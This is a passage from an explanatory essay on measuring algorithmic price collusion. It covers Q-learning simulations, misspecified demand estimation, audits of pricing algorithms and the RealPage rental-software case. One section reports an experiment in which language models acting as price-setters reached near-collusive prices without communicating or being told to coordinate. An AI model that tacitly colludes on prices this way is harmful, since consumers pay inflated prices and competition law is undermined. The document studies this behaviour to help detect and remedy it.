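| 0.3 | 72.11 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 76.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 85.09 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The conversion from Δ to κ depends on demand. In Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira's demand system, a Δ of 0.8 corresponds to a κ of 0.58 if the diversion ratio is 0.2, and to 0.79 if it is 0.8. The conversion also assumes that prices are below the monopoly level. Profit falls as prices rise above that level, so in the running example a Δ of 0.8 also fits a price of 114.91 and a κ of 1.26.

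### Forcing an algorithm to undercut

If two algorithms each charge 85 in the running example, the implied κ is 0.65 whatever the reason for the price. The algorithms may be deterring each other from undercutting, like the earlier pair of firms with a discount factor of 0.3, or neither may have learned that cutting its price to 71 would raise its profit by about 190 per period.

A simulation can separate these cases. The researcher switches off learning, forces one algorithm to undercut for one period, and then lets both algorithms continue with the strategies they have learned. The undercut was unprofitable if the rival's response cost the first algorithm more than it gained. A record of prices can't provide this test if no firm undercut during the period it covers.

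When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back to where they had been. They interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. Critics objected that the algorithms needed about a million periods to learn it, which would take over a century if prices changed every hour.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a faster method called soft actor-critic in the same market. It uses neural networks, so what an algorithm learns from one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing, the average Δ across 100 runs was about 0.3. Frick then forced each algorithm in turn to charge its most profitable price against the rival's last price. This one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases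 the rival typically punished for one period, and prices then gradually recovered.

The 36% does not measure how many runs ended in collusion. The same figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Bertrand-Nash level. An algorithm that already charges nearly its best price has little to gain by deviating, so it can pass the test without any threat from its rival. The failures were also mild, with profitable undercuts typically gaining only hundredths of a percent.

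A Δ of 0.3 does not require much learning either. Frick gives a profit gain of 40% for prices drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range, so two firms pricing this way would have earned more than the average pair of algorithms. An outsider could still calculate a positive κ for these firms.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market and confirmed the original pattern. The rival's price fell after an undercut in 1,013 pairs, and the one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the incentive constraint requires every deviation to be unprofitable, including longer and more complex ones. When they calculated the best possible deviation against each frozen rival, it raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one algorithm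 could have gained by deviating.

They also forced algorithms to raise their prices to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut. This doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, because a trigger strategy may react to any departure from the agreed price. The profitable deviations are stronger evidence against such a scheme, because they mean that the threatened punishment was too weak to make every deviation unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions neither algorithm could gain by deviating from the path of play. The two studies trained their algorithms for different lengths of time and under different stopping rules, so these shares are not directly comparable.

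Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured collusion by price instead of profit. Prices were on average 67% of the way from the Bertrand-Nash level to the monopoly level. If both firms always charged the average price, Δ would be about 0.87 and κ about 0.63. When the researchers paired each algorithm with a partner from a different training run, prices were only 13% of the way between the two levels, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.15. The weight therefore applies to a particular pair of algorithms, and a firm that bought one of them could not count on the same price against a new rival.

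How much pricing algorithms collude also depends on the settings their designers choose. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let two designers choose how fast their Q-learning algorithms learn, how often they experiment, and how much they value future profit. They simulated a million combinations of these settings in a market for identical products. When each designer chose the most profitable settings for itself, given the other's choice, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required the designers to coordinate their settings.

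### High prices without any threat

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, finds little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. A simpler approach is to fit a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, charge the price that would maximize profit on that curve, and then update the curve. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this approach can raise prices when the fitted curve leaves out competitors' prices.

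Their demand equations include the running example as a special case. Suppose that in firm 1's data, firm 2's price has tended to rise by θ whenever firm 1's price rose by 1. A price rise of 1 then appears to cost firm 1 only 1 − 0.5θ sales, because firm 2's higher price sent some customers back. If firm 1 treats this as the true effect of its own price, it will settle at

p = q/(1 − 0.5θ).

This is the pricing formula for a firm with a profit weight of κ = θ. If the two prices have always moved together, θ is 1 and both firms charge the monopoly price. If the prices have moved independently, θ is 0 and both firms charge 66.67.

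Prices can start to move together without any coordination. Suppose both firms begin with independent random prices around 50. Their first fitted curves are roughly correct, and based on them each firm charges about 62.50, so both prices rise at the same time. The data then include a joint price increase after which sales fell surprisingly little, and each firm concludes that its customers are not very sensitive to price. Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial experimental prices vary very little and the process runs long enough, prices in this case rise all the way to 100. If both firms begin around 80 instead, their prices stay there, and an outsider would calculate a κ of 0.5.

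Neither firm is deterring the other. When its rival charges 80, a firm could raise its profit from 4,800 to 4,900 by charging 70, but its fitted demand curve does not show this gain.

High prices are guaranteed if the firms' initial average prices are fairly similar and on the same side of the Bertrand-Nash price. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of initial average prices meet this condition. Baek and colleagues cite two studies in which firms keep making independent random price changes, and prices return to the Bertrand-Nash level unless something else links them. These changes let each firm see how its sales respond when only its own price moves.

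### Access to the algorithm or to its prices

A competition authority would like to know which of these mechanisms it is facing. If two Q-learning algorithms can each choose from 15 prices and remember only the last period, each has 225 possible pairs of past prices to respond to. Once they settle on one pair, further price data show only how they respond to that pair, not how they would respond to the other 224.

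Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an authority that can query the frozen algorithms for the prices they would charge in every situation, and so map how prices would move from any starting point. In many collusive equilibria, most routes back to the high price pass through the same punishment state, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure how many routes share a single state. Across 1,800 simulated pairs, this measure had a 0.67 correlation with Δ. Computing the measure requires no information about costs or demand.

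Eschenbaum and Meylahn argue that access to the algorithm is more informative than its price history, but they don't test the two against each other. Their measure also misses algorithms that punish permanently, because prices then never return to the high level. A shared route back to that level is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that most of their pairs would return to the same prices after any disturbance. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their measure as a screen, not a finding of collusion.

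An authority without such access has to rely on data, and unknown costs are then a problem again. In the simulations in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a regulator who knew very little about a seller's cost could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

### Language models as price-setters

Firms can also use language models to set prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four language models in a market with four firms and logit demand. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee instructed each model to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate, but they received a table of the last 20 periods and their own short notes. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each of 11 combinations of models.

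| All four firms use | Profit-gain index Δ |
|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| GPT | No gain |

The GPT result looks competitive because the firms' prices drifted above the monopoly level, where customers stop buying from any of them. In this market, the monopoly price is 2.05, and a common price of about 2.71 gives each firm its Bertrand-Nash profit. At that price, the profit-gain index is zero, while the implied profit weight is about 5.6. Neither number describes a sensible attempt to collude, so it is necessary to look at the price itself to see what went wrong.

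In mixed markets, Gemini tended to pull prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A single κ would hide this difference. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so its threat of retaliation was weak. Stronger models might behave differently. Lee does not treat the models' written plans as evidence of what determined their prices.

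### Rental-pricing software

Field evidence is scarcer. The best-known case, the German retail petrol market, provides evidence on margins, not on profit weights. According to Frick's summary of the 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors, stations' average margins rose by almost a third after they and their nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted.

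*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tests profit weights directly for American apartments. Many landlords follow rents recommended by software. The main programs are YieldStar, made by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings in the paper's data used such software.

Rent-setting software can benefit tenants. Landlords who used it charged lower rents than others during the recession of 2008 to 2010 and filled more of their apartments. They charged more during the recovery. But where more nearby buildings used the same software, users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Responding better to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. This pattern therefore suggests coordination, although local cost differences could also produce it.

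To distinguish between the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019 and applied a pairwise Rivers-Vuong-type test. The test compares a model in which landlords place zero weight on the profits of other users of the same software with one in which they place a weight of one. A test statistic above 1.96 significantly favours a weight of one.

| Landlords | Test statistic |
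|---|---|
| LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| Users of either product after the purchase, 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

The test did not find significant evidence that users of one product put weight on the profits of users of the other. For users of the same product before the purchase, the test also favoured intermediate weights over zero, so the evidence against a weight of zero is stronger than the evidence for a weight of exactly one.

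Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised markups by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019. That comes to about $1.25 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The slides they presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026 give $53 per month, which corresponds to the paper's estimate for hypothetical joint pricing by all RealPage customers.

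An increase of $25 is under 2% of the average rent of $1,431, which seems small for a weight of one. The increase is small mostly because the diversion ratio is low. Of the tenants who leave a building in the data, 79% move to housing outside the data, and about a third of the apartments in the other buildings in the data use pricing software. So only about 7% of departing tenants would move to a building with such software. Estimated demand implies a markup of around $440 for a single building, and 7% of that is about $31.

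A PYMNTS article that draws on work by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol adds another reason. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a rival, so such buildings are poor substitutes and their owners have less to gain from coordinating.

The size of the markup also depends heavily on the demand estimates. In *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers quotes an earlier draft, in which a 1% rent increase cost a typical building 4.8% of its tenants. In the 2026 version, the figure is 3.3%. For a landlord with one building and a weight of zero, this change raises the implied markup from 21% to 31% of the rent, or by about $140, which is more than five times the estimated effect of coordination. Errors in the demand estimates affect the pairwise test less than they affect the dollar figures.

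A more basic objection is that software can change rents by pooling information, even if every landlord cares only about its own profit. Choosing between profit weights of zero and one does not settle whether this happens. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have begun to study the question in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, using a model that allows for both information sharing and collusion.

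Calder-Wang and Kim also can't see how the software calculates rents. They mention that its designers may have programmed it to maximise joint profit, that it may have learned to coordinate, or that it may have underestimated how sensitive tenants are to rent. Baek and colleagues simulated the last possibility using demand estimates for Boston from the 2024 draft. Rents rose above the Bertrand-Nash level under a wide range of starting conditions, although no landlord in the simulation gave any weight to another's profit.

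### What a positive weight establishes

When costs and demand are known, a positive κ shows that an algorithm charges more than the price that would maximize its own profit given its rival's current price. In field data, this conclusion is only as reliable as the demand estimates and instruments used to reach it. In both cases, a positive κ does not show that the algorithm would punish an undercut, that it gives any weight to its rival's profit, or that its designer intended high prices.

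The right remedy depends on the cause of high prices. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would stop its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents and remove features that limit rent reductions. These terms could work if the software coordinates landlords through shared data. They would do much less if rents are high for the reason Baek and colleagues describe, because each landlord in their model already uses only its own data. In that case, more independent price experiments would help. A κ of one would be consistent with either cause.
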